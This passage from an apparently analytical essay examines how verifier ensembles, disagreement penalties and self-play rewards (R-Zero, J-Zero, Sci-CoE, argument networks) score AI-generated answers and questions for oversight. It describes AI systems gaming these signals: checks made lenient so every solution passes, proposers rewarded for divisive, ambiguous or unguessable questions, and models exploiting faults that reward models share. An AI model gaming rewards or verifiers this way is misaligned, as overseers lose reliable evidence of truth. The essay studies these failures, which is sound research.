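The bell curve is a strong assumption. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it 0. The average is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. When β is 5, the exact formula and the variance rule both give 0.78. When β is 0.05, the exact formula gives 0.08, but the variance rule gives −0.80, far below any model's score.

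Variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five models, the estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because estimating the full shape of the distribution would be even harder. They report no experiments, so they explain what each rule assumes but don't show which works best.

### Scoring each step of an argument

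A single score for a long argument doesn't show which step the verifiers doubted. Argument networks, a proposal for supervising future AI systems more capable than people, score each step separately. An AI has to present its case as a network of small steps, each with its own assumptions and conclusion. Other AI systems predict whether human reviewers would accept each step if they saw it alone, preferably without knowing what the whole argument is about. A scoring rule then combines these predictions.

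The rule can consider who disagrees as well as how many do. Suppose fewer than one in a thousand of the reviewers who are hardest to fool reject a typical step, but one in a hundred of them reject a particular step. The variance of their verdicts on that step is only about 0.01, so an ordinary penalty would hardly change its score. A rule that compares the step's rejection rate with those of other steps could still flag it.

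The proposal also includes a test of the scoring rule. An AI builds the best argument it can for a claim, then the best it can for its opposite. If both get high scores, the rule isn't trustworthy, because at least one of the arguments must be wrong.

For example, someone could argue that 8,633 is not prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633, or that it is prime because no prime below 50 divides it. Suppose the predicted acceptance rates for these two steps are 99% and 70%. A rule that passes every step above 60% would accept both conclusions. The overseer could raise the threshold, or give more weight to reviewers who know to test every prime up to the square root.

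AI systems could help design the scoring rules, but a rule could then pass the test just by favouring one conclusion. The proposal therefore limits the parts an AI can use to build a rule. For instance, a rule might use predicted answers to "is this step clearly worded?", but not to a question about whether the step supports a particular conclusion.

Even a rule that passes the test can favour a falsehood. If nearly all reviewers share a misconception, an argument for it will score well and an argument against it will score badly, so no contradiction appears. The test also needs accurate predictions of human judgement and an AI that tries equally hard to argue each side. The proposal leaves open how to get such an AI.

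### Why more verifiers may add little

If verifiers often make the same mistakes, adding more of them doesn't help much. He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-CoE*, give a formula for this. Suppose each of M verifiers is wrong with probability ε, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of their average judgement is

Var = ε(1 − ε)/M · [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is inversely proportional to the number of verifiers. When ρ is 1, the bracket equals M and cancels the division by M, so adding verifiers does not reduce the variance. The table assumes each verifier is wrong 20% of the time. The last column shows how many verifiers with independent errors would give the same variance as the correlated panel.

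| Verifiers | Variance, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.5 | Equivalent independent verifiers when ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.008 | 0.084 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.081 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred verifiers are worth about two independent ones. In general, no panel can be worth more than 1/ρ.

The penalty also becomes less useful as verifiers share more of their mistakes, because it shrinks even though they are wrong just as often. The average spread of judgements within the panel is ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ)(M − 1)/M. For five verifiers that are wrong 20% of the time, this is 0.128 when their errors are independent, 0.064 when ρ is 0.5 and zero when ρ is 1.

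In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured these correlations on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models in the Qwen family, and 0.47 between models from different developers. By the formula, a panel could be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent verifiers if it used one model, and 2.1 if it used models from different developers.

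The formula is too pessimistic for questions with many possible answers. Several models may fail on the same hard question but give different wrong answers, so the right answer may still be the most common. A true-or-false claim has only one wrong verdict, so all mistaken verifiers agree with each other.

We can estimate the difference with Liu's model of consensus, which assumes that some questions are harder than others for every solver, and that a mistaken solver gives the most popular wrong answer with probability s. If four solvers are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all four are wrong is 7.0%, compared with 0.16% if their errors were independent. On a true-or-false claim, 7.0% is also the chance that they agree on the wrong verdict. If the question has many possible answers and s is 0.5, the chance that all four give the most popular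 wrong answer is 0.44%. Good results for consensus on open-ended problems may therefore not carry over to a panel that votes on whether Lemma 23.8 is true.

### When verifiers learn to agree

Training can make verifiers agree more without making them more accurate. In *Sci-CoE*, one language model solves scientific questions and also writes checks for the solutions. A larger model applies every check to every solution and records a pass or a fail. Training starts with 4,000 questions that have known answers, then moves to questions without them. On these, a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. A check is rewarded for rejecting unpopular solutions, but only if it accepts every solution that passes at least 80% of the checks.

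A check loses reward if it rejects even one popular solution, so lenient checks are the safest. The model can write checks that almost every solution passes, such as whether the solution follows the right format. If every solution passes every check, all solutions get the maximum reward, and the solver can't learn which ones are better. The verifiers' disagreement score is then zero because they no longer check anything important.

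He and colleagues saw part of this happen. When they rewarded agreement alone, the model wrote many similar and overly simple checks. Its accuracy didn't fall, but it hardly improved. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6% after the training stage with known answers and 63.1% after training on agreement, a gain of one question.

Their remedy adds two rewards based on the meaning of each check, which a separate model represents as a point in space. One favours checks near the centre of the group, to discourage irrelevant ones, and the other favours checks that lie in different directions from the centre, to encourage variety. The two rewards brought the GPQA-Diamond score to 64.1% and raised the average over three tests from 44.4% to 45.0%. The stage with known answers seems to have mattered more. When He and colleagues left it out and rewarded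 agreement alone, the average was 43.5%, slightly below the 43.9% the model scored before this training.

Varied checks can catch real mistakes. In one example, a solution gave six plates for a distillation column that needed seven. A general check of the reasoning passed the solution, but a stage-by-stage recalculation failed it. However, checks with different wording or methods can still share an error. Two checks could approach a problem from opposite directions and still use the same wrong constant.

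### Consensus between different models

Despite these problems, Liu found that agreement between separately trained models can be a good guide to the right answer. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers to each question. Three models from other developers then each answered the question once, without seeing the candidates or each other's work. Liu chose the candidate that matched the most answers from these three models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for this method, for two methods that use only one model, and for the best possible choice from the same candidates.

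| Test | Majority among Qwen's answers | Qwen scoring its own answers | Agreement with other models | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |

OlympiadBench, with 674 questions, provides stronger evidence than AIME, where the result looks impressive but comes from only 30 questions. The gain on GPQA-Diamond over a simple majority could be due to chance. A panel of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave similar results.

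Unanimous agreement was also much more reliable on some subjects than on others. When four models answered the questions directly, they all agreed on 85% of problems in the MATH-500 test and were right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, they all agreed on 48% of questions but were right on only 70.2% of those. A penalty for disagreement would not have lowered the scores of the unanimous answers that were wrong.

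On six GPQA-Diamond questions, all four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. Liu attributes two of these to the marking. Each of the other four seems to come from a habit the models share. In a chemistry question, for example, all the models gave the energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram.

Liu also tried consensus as a training reward. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school math problems, then trained on solutions whose answers matched a target. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points when the target was its own most common answer, by 4.5 points when it was the consensus of three other models, and by 5.5 points when it was the true answer. Both kinds of consensus slightly lowered its score on GSM8K, a test with the same kind of problems as the training set.

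For a model with seven billion parameters, the advantage of asking other models mostly disappeared. The model gained 9.0 points on MATH-500 from its own majority answers, 8.5 from other models' consensus and 10.5 from the true answers. Liu ran each version only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

These experiments used one round of selecting solutions and training on them. Longer reinforcement learning would give a model more chances to find answers that the whole panel wrongly accepts, much as Eisenstein and colleagues' models found faults that their reward models shared. Liu leaves such training to future work.

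### True claims that few verifiers understand

A penalty for disagreement can also cause a correct answer to be ranked too low. In the first table of this section, answer B got 2.6 from one reward model and 0.6 from the others. The high score may be a mistake, or that model may be the only one that scored an excellent answer correctly. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the scores.

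Suppose only one of five verifiers can follow a new proof of Lemma 23.8. That verifier gives the proof a 95% chance of being right, and the other four, being unsure, give it 50%. The average is 0.59, and subtracting the variance lowers it only to 0.56, so averaging lowers the score much more than the variance penalty does. If the other four mistake the unfamiliar method for an error and answer 10%, the average is 0.27 and the penalty nearly halves it, to 0.15. A familiar but false claim that all five verifiers rate at 80% keeps its score of 0.80.

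This drawback is hard to avoid, because unusual answers are often what the penalty is meant to catch. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty term when choosing the best of several answers, and says the method works if that term is small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. But a model may well produce an atypical answer either by exploiting a flaw in the reward or by using a new idea.

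Verifiers may also disagree because they interpret the goal differently. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward based on both the model's own uncertainty and disagreement among three simulated human annotators. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid risky actions, but applied to claims, it would also lower the score of a well-supported answer only because people dispute what counts as a good one.

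Some evidence suggests that consensus passes over right answers, though it doesn't show how many of them were unfamiliar. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen's 12 candidates per question included a right answer for about 105 of the 198 questions, but Liu's method chose it for only about 71. Some of the missed answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model can easily hit the right option by chance in 12 attempts at a multiple-choice question.

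If difficult but correct proofs keep losing reward in training, the proposer will probably write fewer of them, and verifiers trained on its output will have fewer chances to learn to understand them.

An overseer can instead respond to disagreement by putting more effort into checking the claim. Liu tested this by asking two models first and calling on all four only when those two disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the four-model panel's accuracy of 95.6% with an average of 2.2 model calls per problem instead of four. On GPQA-Diamond, 70% of the questions went to the full panel. The extra models may not understand a new proof any better than the first two, but the disagreement at least adds computing time instead of lowering the proposer's reward.

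## Rewarding a proposer when solvers disagree

A penalty for disagreement steers a model away from hard problems, but a model needs hard problems to improve. If a solver gives the same answer to a question on every attempt, training on that question changes very little. Self-play designs therefore instead reward a proposer for questions to which the solver's answers vary between attempts.

### One iteration of R-Zero

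*R-Zero* starts with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. One iteration goes like this:

1. The Challenger writes a batch of questions. Its prompt asks for original competition problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.
2. The Solver, which stays fixed for now, attempts each question ten times.
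3. Each question earns the Challenger a reward, which is highest when half of the attempts give the plurality answer.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of question more likely. Steps 1 to 4 happen five times.
5. The Challenger, now fixed, writes 8,000 new questions. The Solver attempts each of them ten times, and a filter keeps those with three to seven matching answers.
6. The Solver trains on the remaining questions. An attempt earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

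The next iteration starts with the improved Solver. If the Solver now answers the earlier kinds of questions consistently, the Challenger has to write different kinds to earn the same reward.

For both players, training compares each output's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the Challenger writes four questions that earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.5, so training makes the Challenger more likely to write questions like the last two and less likely to write questions like the first two. If all four earn the same reward, the Challenger learns nothing from them.

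With this reward alone, the Challenger could find one divisive question and keep rewriting it. *R-Zero* therefore subtracts a repetition penalty. It compares the questions in a batch using BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share, and groups those with similar wording. The penalty for each question is the fraction of the batch that falls in its group. In a batch of 16 with four near-copies, each copy loses 4/16, or 0.25, while a question unlike any other loses 1/16. If the Solver is evenly split on both kinds, each copy gets a reward of 0.75 and the unusual question gets 0.94. But BLEU compares only wording, so two questions that need the same method can avoid the penalty if they describe different situations.

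Removing either the penalty or the filter lowered the Solver's scores in tests with Qwen3-4B. Without the penalty, its average on seven mathematics tests fell from 49.1% to 45.8%. Without the filter, that average fell to 47.4%, and its average on three general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%, barely above the 26.3% that the model scored before training. The researchers suspect that the filter removes many ill-posed questions, although they didn't count them.

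### How much the reward adds

A Solver might improve simply by practising on questions that another copy of itself wrote. To separate this effect from that of the Challenger's reward, *R-Zero* also trained Solvers on questions from an untrained Challenger. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Tests | Before training | Untrained Challenger | Trained Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
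| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | General | 26.3 | 28.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | General | 32.0 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Mathematics | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-3B | General | 7.5 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mathematics | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | General | 11.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |

(The abstract of *R-Zero* gives gains of 6.49 and 7.54 points for Qwen3-4B, but the paper's own tables give 7.36 and 4.81.)

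Training the Challenger helped in every row. In mathematics, it added 4.9 points for Qwen3-4B and between 1.5 and 1.8 points for the other models. For Qwen3-8B, this was about a third of the total gain, and the rest came from practice on questions from an untrained Challenger.

Without any labels, Qwen3-4B did almost as well as a copy trained on human-labelled problems. The copy averaged 50.5% on the same mathematics tests. This result is impressive, but it may also mean that the model already had most of the ability and only needed practice using it.

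### The labels get worse

The Solver's pseudo-labels became less reliable as training went on. *R-Zero* took 200 questions from each of the first three iterations and compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, which it treated as always right. The share of labels that matched fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. A second comparison, with labels from Gemini, gave lower figures and covered a fourth iteration.

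| Iteration | Labels matching GPT-4o (%) | Labels matching Gemini (%) | Solver's mathematics average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 56.2 | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| 4 | – | 42.2 | 46.5 |

The true figures are uncertain because GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, and an ill-posed question may have no right label. The downward trend is easier to trust because Wei and colleagues found it in their own run of ordinary self-play, where people checked and corrected the reference answers. Label accuracy in that run fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

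Some of this decline follows from the reward. The Challenger's reward is highest when the leading answer gets only half the votes, and an answer with half the votes is usually less likely to be right than one with nine out of ten. Chengsong Huang, one of the *R-Zero* researchers, acknowledged to VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

The Solver kept improving through the third iteration, even though fewer than half of its labels matched Gemini's by then. In the fourth, its average fell by 2.6 points. Bad labels alone don't seem to explain the fall, because a much smaller 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first iteration, when 71% of its labels still matched. The researchers suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety or amplify its existing biases.

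Using separate copies of the model to write and answer the questions helped. When one model did both, the share of labels matching the reference fell from 63.4% to 32.6% in three iterations, and the mathematics average declined from the second iteration onwards. The researchers think the shared model was too confident about questions it had written itself.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps the same loop but gives the Challenger some human-written examples to imitate and adds human-written questions to the Solver's training.

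### Any split will do

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder reward. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and the only input is a prompt that sets a topic, such as algebra word problems. The solver attempts each question four times. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers match, and 0 if all four match or all four differ. A 3–1 split therefore earns as much as a 2–2 split.

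For programming problems, the proposer also writes five tests, each with an input and the expected output. The solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. Running a program is more reliable than counting votes, but only if the tests are right. If one expected output is wrong, a correct program passes the other four tests and the proposer still earns 1.

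Qwen2.5 models with three billion parameters improved on all three tests that Chen and colleagues used. The reported scores are the best reached in 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, so they slightly overstate the models' performance.

| Test | Before training (%) | Proposer never updated (%) | Proposer updated every five steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
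| Linear equations | 44.0 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| Programming | 32.0 | 34.3 | 39.1 |

Most of the gain in multiplication and algebra appeared even when the proposer learned nothing. In programming, though, training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the required format, whether or not the answer matched the others. This raised the score on linear equations by about 11 points, to 55.3%, compared with a gain of 16 points for the full method. A model can evidently improve a good deal from a reward that contains no information about the answer. This may help explain how *R-Zero*'s Solver kept improving while so many of its labels were wrong.

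Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not ensure that the questions are reasonable or relevant. They also warn that training can reinforce mistakes that the solver makes consistently.

### Paying for low scores

Voting doesn't work for tasks such as writing a resignation email, because no two good answers are the same. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the vote with a Judge, a reward model that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The Challenger earns 1 minus the Solver's average score, less a repetition penalty. Its reward therefore depends on how low the Judge's scores are, not on whether the Solver's answers differ.

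At the next stage, a program uses disagreement to choose the Solver's training tasks, picking those with the largest standard deviation among the Judge's scores. Suppose five answers to one task all score 0.2, while five answers to another score 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The first task earns the Challenger 0.8, but its standard deviation is zero, so the Solver is unlikely to train on it. The second earns the Challenger only 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 0.36. The Challenger can therefore earn the most from tasks that are useless for training, including impossible ones.

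The Judge starts as an existing reward model that can already tell good answers from bad, so it brings in outside knowledge that *R-Zero* doesn't have. Chu and colleagues then train it further during the loop on pairs of answers, assuming that one answer in each pair is better. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver has practised answering. In the other half, an answer the models assembled from several easier subtasks should be better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

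Chu and colleagues tested these assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to compare the answers. In the first iteration, Claude preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 87.9% of the time, but preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, only about 55% of the Judge's early training labels agreed with Claude. The assembled answers began winning more than half of their comparisons in the fourth iteration and later won 70% to 80%.

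Qwen3-4B improved for all ten iterations. Its average score rose from 44.9% to 54.4% on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks, which other language models graded. When Chu and colleagues ran *R-Zero* for comparison, it peaked after two iterations. With a fixed Judge, the averages still reached 52.7% and 16.4, so training the Judge explains the later gains better than the early ones. Llama-3.2-3B improved much less, gaining 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

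### Starting from the answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) avoids pseudo-labels by giving the proposer an answer from a public training set at the start. If the answer is a person's name, for example, the proposer searches for facts about that person and writes a question that should lead to the name. The solver sees only the question and has to find the answer with its own searches. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate, so it is highest when every attempt fails.

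The easiest way for a proposer to make every attempt fail is to write a question that doesn't lead to the answer. Lu and colleagues therefore give the solver the documents the proposer found and ask it the question without letting it search. If the solver can't produce the reference answer from those documents, the program discards the question.

Vague questions can still pass this check. A proposer that has read five biographies might ask, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can answer from the five documents, but the question is meaningless to anyone who hasn't seen them. Lu and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing in four unrelated documents, so that a vague question is more likely to have a different answer.

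The check proved essential. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tests of simple factual questions and four of multi-step questions.

| Training | Simple questions (%) | Multi-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Self-play with the check | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Self-play with the check and four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |

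Without the check, self-play achieved almost nothing. Every question came with a reference answer, but even a correct answer doesn't help if the question doesn't ask for it.

Over all seven tests, the model gained 8.0 points when both the proposer and the solver learned, but only 2.7 when the proposer stayed fixed. The solver soon got about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions right and had little left to learn from them.

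### What each reward can detect

The next table compares three of these rewards on one question that the solver attempts ten times. It omits repetition penalties and assumes the question has passed any document check. The "even split" column follows *R-Zero*, "any split" follows Chen and colleagues, and "wrong answers" follows Lu and colleagues.

| Solver's ten answers | Reward for an even split | Reward for any split | Reward for wrong answers |
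|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the same wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Six correct, four the same wrong answer | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Four correct, six the same wrong answer | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

A reward that depends only on votes is the same whether the six matching answers are right or wrong. It is also zero when the solver makes the same mistake every time, even though the solver could learn a lot from that question. The reward for wrong answers detects both cases, because someone supplied the answer before the proposer wrote the question. Nobody can do that for Lemma 23.8, because the answer is what the overseer wants to find out.

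*J-Zero* doesn't fit the table, because its reward depends on the Judge's scores. If the Judge gives a high score to a fluent but wrong answer, the Challenger earns little for exposing the mistake.

### A panel of three solvers

Selvendran and Zhang kept *R-Zero*'s loop and changed the Challenger's reward. They worried that a single Solver would grow confident and give the same answer every time. The reward would then fall to zero, even on questions that another model would answer differently.

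Two of the three solvers on their panel are copies of the Solver from *R-Zero*'s first iteration, and the third is the smaller Llama model. The Challenger's reward is

uncertainty + 0.5 × disagreement − repetition penalty

where uncertainty is the halved *R-Zero* score for all 30 answers together, and disagreement is the normalised entropy of the three plurality answers.

This reward favours questions that produce three different answers. If each solver gives a different answer from the others and repeats it all ten times, the leading answer has a third of the votes and the uncertainty is 0.33. The disagreement is 1, which adds 0.5, for a total of 0.83. In the earlier example, where all three solvers answer "A" six times and "B" four times, the total is 0.40.

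Disagreement contributed more to the reward than uncertainty did, although Selvendran and Zhang describe uncertainty as the main part because it has the larger weight. Average disagreement rose from 0.609 to 0.718 over eight batches of questions, or from 0.30 to 0.36 after halving, while uncertainty stayed close to 0.20. Uncertainty showed no sign of the collapse that had prompted the new reward, at least within this single iteration.

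We can work out which kinds of split became more common by combining the averages with the standard deviations that Selvendran and Zhang also report. With three solvers, the disagreement score can only be 0, 0.58 or 1. If a is the share of questions with three different plurality answers and b is the share with a two-to-one split, the average score is a + 0.58b and the average squared score is a + 0.34b.

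In the first batch, the average score was 0.609 and the standard deviation was 0.336, so the average squared score was 0.609² + 0.336², or about 0.484. Subtracting this from 0.609 leaves 0.125, which must equal about 0.244b, so b is about 0.51 and a is about 0.31. The table gives the results for the first and last batches, assuming that all three solvers answered every question.

| Plurality answers | First batch (%) | Last batch (%) |
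|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 17 | 7 |
| Two the same | 51 | 51 |
| All three different | 31 | 42 |

The rise in the average therefore came from fewer unanimous questions and more three-way splits. If a question has exactly one right answer, a three-way split means at least two solvers are wrong. It also means the two copies of the Qwen Solver disagree. Since they differ only in temperature, part of the disagreement between solvers that this reward measures is one model's uncertainty.

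After training on the new questions, the Solver did slightly better on three competition mathematics tests and slightly worse on GSM8K, which contains easier school problems.

| Test | *R-Zero*, one iteration (%) | With the panel reward (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.20 | 60.40 | +1.20 |
| AMC | 44.38 | 45.70 | +1.32 |
| Olympiad | 29.48 | 30.96 | +1.48 |
| Average of these three | 44.35 | 45.69 | +1.34 |
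| GSM8K | 89.99 | 89.39 | −0.60 |

Selvendran and Zhang attribute the loss on GSM8K to a smaller set of training questions with fewer routine problems.

The comparison isn't quite fair to *R-Zero*, because the baseline Solver had one iteration of training and the new reward was applied in an additional iteration. A fair test would give the baseline a second iteration with its ordinary reward. In *R-Zero*'s own experiments, the second iteration added about 0.4 points to the mathematics average. That figure comes from a different set of tests, so it can't be subtracted directly from 1.34, but some of the improvement may be due to the extra training.

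The models were also small (three and four billion parameters), and the experiment covered only one iteration with the new reward. *R-Zero* improved for three iterations before it declined, so one iteration can't show whether a panel prevents the decline. Selvendran and Zhang acknowledge that they haven't tested this. They also don't report checking whether the new questions were well posed or their pseudo-labels correct, although they cite *R-Zero*'s falling label accuracy as a reason for their work.

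### Harder questions or worse ones

A rise in the reward from 0.609 to 0.718 could mean that the Challenger learned to write harder questions, since three solvers can easily make three different mistakes on a difficult problem. It could also mean that the Challenger learned to write vaguer questions, which the solvers interpret in different ways. In either case, the rise would be the same if about 11 questions in every 100 changed from unanimous answers to three-way splits.

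One question can become harder and vaguer at the same time. Chen and colleagues illustrate their proposer's progress with three arithmetic problems. The first, from the start of training, was 563 + 247 − 189, and the last, from step 20, was

384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111

This question is harder because it involves a power and a division inside a longer sum. But the division doesn't come out evenly, and the question has no instructions on how to give the result. The exact value is 3064/13, or about 235.69, but in the sample that Chen and colleagues print, the solver drops the fraction and answers 235.

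Suppose the panel's three solvers answered 235, 235.69 and 3064/13. Selvendran and Zhang's program treats two numbers as equal only if they differ by no more than about a millionth, so it would count three different answers and give the question the highest possible disagreement score. Only 235 is a real mistake, and even that might be acceptable if the question had asked for a whole number. Adding "give an exact fraction" to the question would probably remove most of the disagreement without making the arithmetic easier.

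The steady average uncertainty score doesn't rule out a change in how much solvers disagree. The score is 0.20 both when the leading answer has 80% of the votes and when it has 20%, so questions could move from near-agreement to widely scattered answers without changing the average.

The better test results also do not show that the questions were sound. *R-Zero*'s Solver improved in its third iteration even though most of the labels did not match Gemini's, so a Solver can evidently benefit from a question set with many bad questions. The 1.34-point gain suggests that some of the new questions were useful, but it is not evidence that the additional disagreement came from those questions.

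A direct check would take fairly little work. Reviewers could read a few hundred questions from the first and last batches, in random order, and decide whether each has exactly one answer and whether the pseudo-label matches it. Wei and colleagues had people verify the answers to 200 questions in a similar way. If three-way splits became more common while the share of ill-posed questions stayed the same, the Challenger probably learned to write harder questions. If both rose, defects in the questions would account for at least part of the higher reward.

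## Why rewarding disagreement can favour question design over truth

Even before anyone reads those questions, there is a reason to expect some defective ones among them. It comes from an argument with four premises:

1. A disagreement score depends only on the solvers' judgements.
2. A claim and its negation get the same score, so the score can't show which of them is true.
3. A proposer trained on the score learns to choose topics and wording that raise it.
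4. Some defective questions divide solvers more than honest hard questions do.

If all four premises hold, a proposer can get a higher reward by designing divisive questions than by finding out what is true. We derived this argument ourselves rather than taking it from published work, though earlier research supports parts of it. The first premise is true by definition, and the second has a short proof. The evidence for the third is observational and mixed. For the fourth, arithmetic shows that such divisive questions exist, but it is still a conjecture that a proposer rewarded for disagreement will drift towards them.

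### A claim and its negation

The proposer's answer doesn't affect the score. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* points out that *R-Zero*'s reward uses the answer the solver votes for, even when the proposer writes an answer along with its question. Chen and colleagues see no inherent reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's, since the two usually start as the same model.

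Suppose five solvers give Bob's claim about Lemma 23.8 probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.064. Now Bob claims the opposite, that the lemma doesn't follow. If the solvers are consistent, they answer 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The average is now 0.4, but the variance is still 0.064. In general, replacing every pᵢ with 1 − pᵢ changes the average from p̄ to 1 − p̄, and

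((1 − pᵢ) − (1 − p̄))² = (pᵢ − p̄)²

so no term in the variance changes. The minority share, the plurality-share score and the entropy don't change either, because swapping "true" and "false" leaves the same number of solvers on each side.

Exactly one of Bob's two claims is true, but he gets the same score for both, so no rule can pick out true claims from the score alone. In any set of claims that also contains the negation of each one, such a rule gives the same verdict on a claim and its negation, so its accuracy over the whole set is exactly 50%. Better solvers don't change this, because although their average may be good evidence about the lemma, the variance is the same whichever side the average favours.

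Real language models are less consistent. A solver might assign a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.4 to its negation, so the two versions can earn different scores. But this difference comes from how the solvers react to the wording, so it gives Bob a reason to try out phrasings but not to check the lemma.

Research on single models provides a close precedent. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method that searches a model's internal activations for a signal that behaves like truth. The signal's values for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, and one of them should be close to 0. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, can satisfy both conditions perfectly.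 Even if the method finds truth, it still needs some labelled answers to show which end of the signal means "true".

The proof shows that such signals exist but doesn't show that a search will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Methods that had separated positive reviews from negative ones often separated the prompts by the added word instead, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

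A similar limit applies to paying people for reports that nobody can verify. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, showed that, for a large class of payment rules, honesty can't always earn more than a scheme in which everyone swaps the labels in the same way, reporting "good" for "bad" and "bad" for "good". They consider such schemes unnatural and risky because of the extreme coordination required. Bob can reverse his claim without coordinating with anyone, by adding the word "not".

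### A hard question against a coin toss

Suppose a large panel votes yes or no on each claim, and the proposer's reward is the variance of the votes. If a share p of the panel accepts the claim, the reward is p(1 − p). The shares in the table are invented.

| Claim | Status | Share that accepts it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,633 is divisible by 89. | True | 90% | 0.09 |
| There are eight whole numbers between 1 and 10. | Ambiguous | 50% | 0.25 |
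| The coin I tossed this morning landed heads. | Unguessable | 50% | 0.25 |

The ambiguous claim and the coin toss each earn nearly three times as much as the true claim, and neither requires the proposer to know anything. The true claim would also earn 0.09 if 90% of the panel wrongly rejected it. With five solvers voting independently, the average rewards are a fifth lower, at 0.072 for the true claim and 0.20 for each of the other two, but the ratio is the same.

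An honest question can also score 0.25, the same as the coin toss, for example when half of the panel can follow a difficult lemma and the other half can't. So a defective question can at best tie with the best honest one. But the honest question is much harder to write, because it has to be at the limit of the solvers' ability. It also stops earning reward once the solvers learn to answer it in training, whereas the proposer can keep asking about new coins.

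The coin toss's reward can also fall to zero if the solvers learn to answer "heads" every time, which is more likely if they train on pseudo-labels. They may also favour one side from the start because language models' coin flips are biased, a problem that *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) tries to reduce. But this bias would have to be large to change the result, since the coin toss still earns 0.21 when 70% of the votes are for heads.

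### Why plurality answers don't remove the coin toss

Selvendran and Zhang ask each of three solvers the same question ten times and compare only each solver's most common answer. It seems reasonable to hope that ten attempts would average out the guessing.

The three solvers almost never disagree about the true claim if each accepts it in 90% of attempts, because each solver's plurality answer is then wrong less than one time in a thousand. The average disagreement score is about 0.0015.

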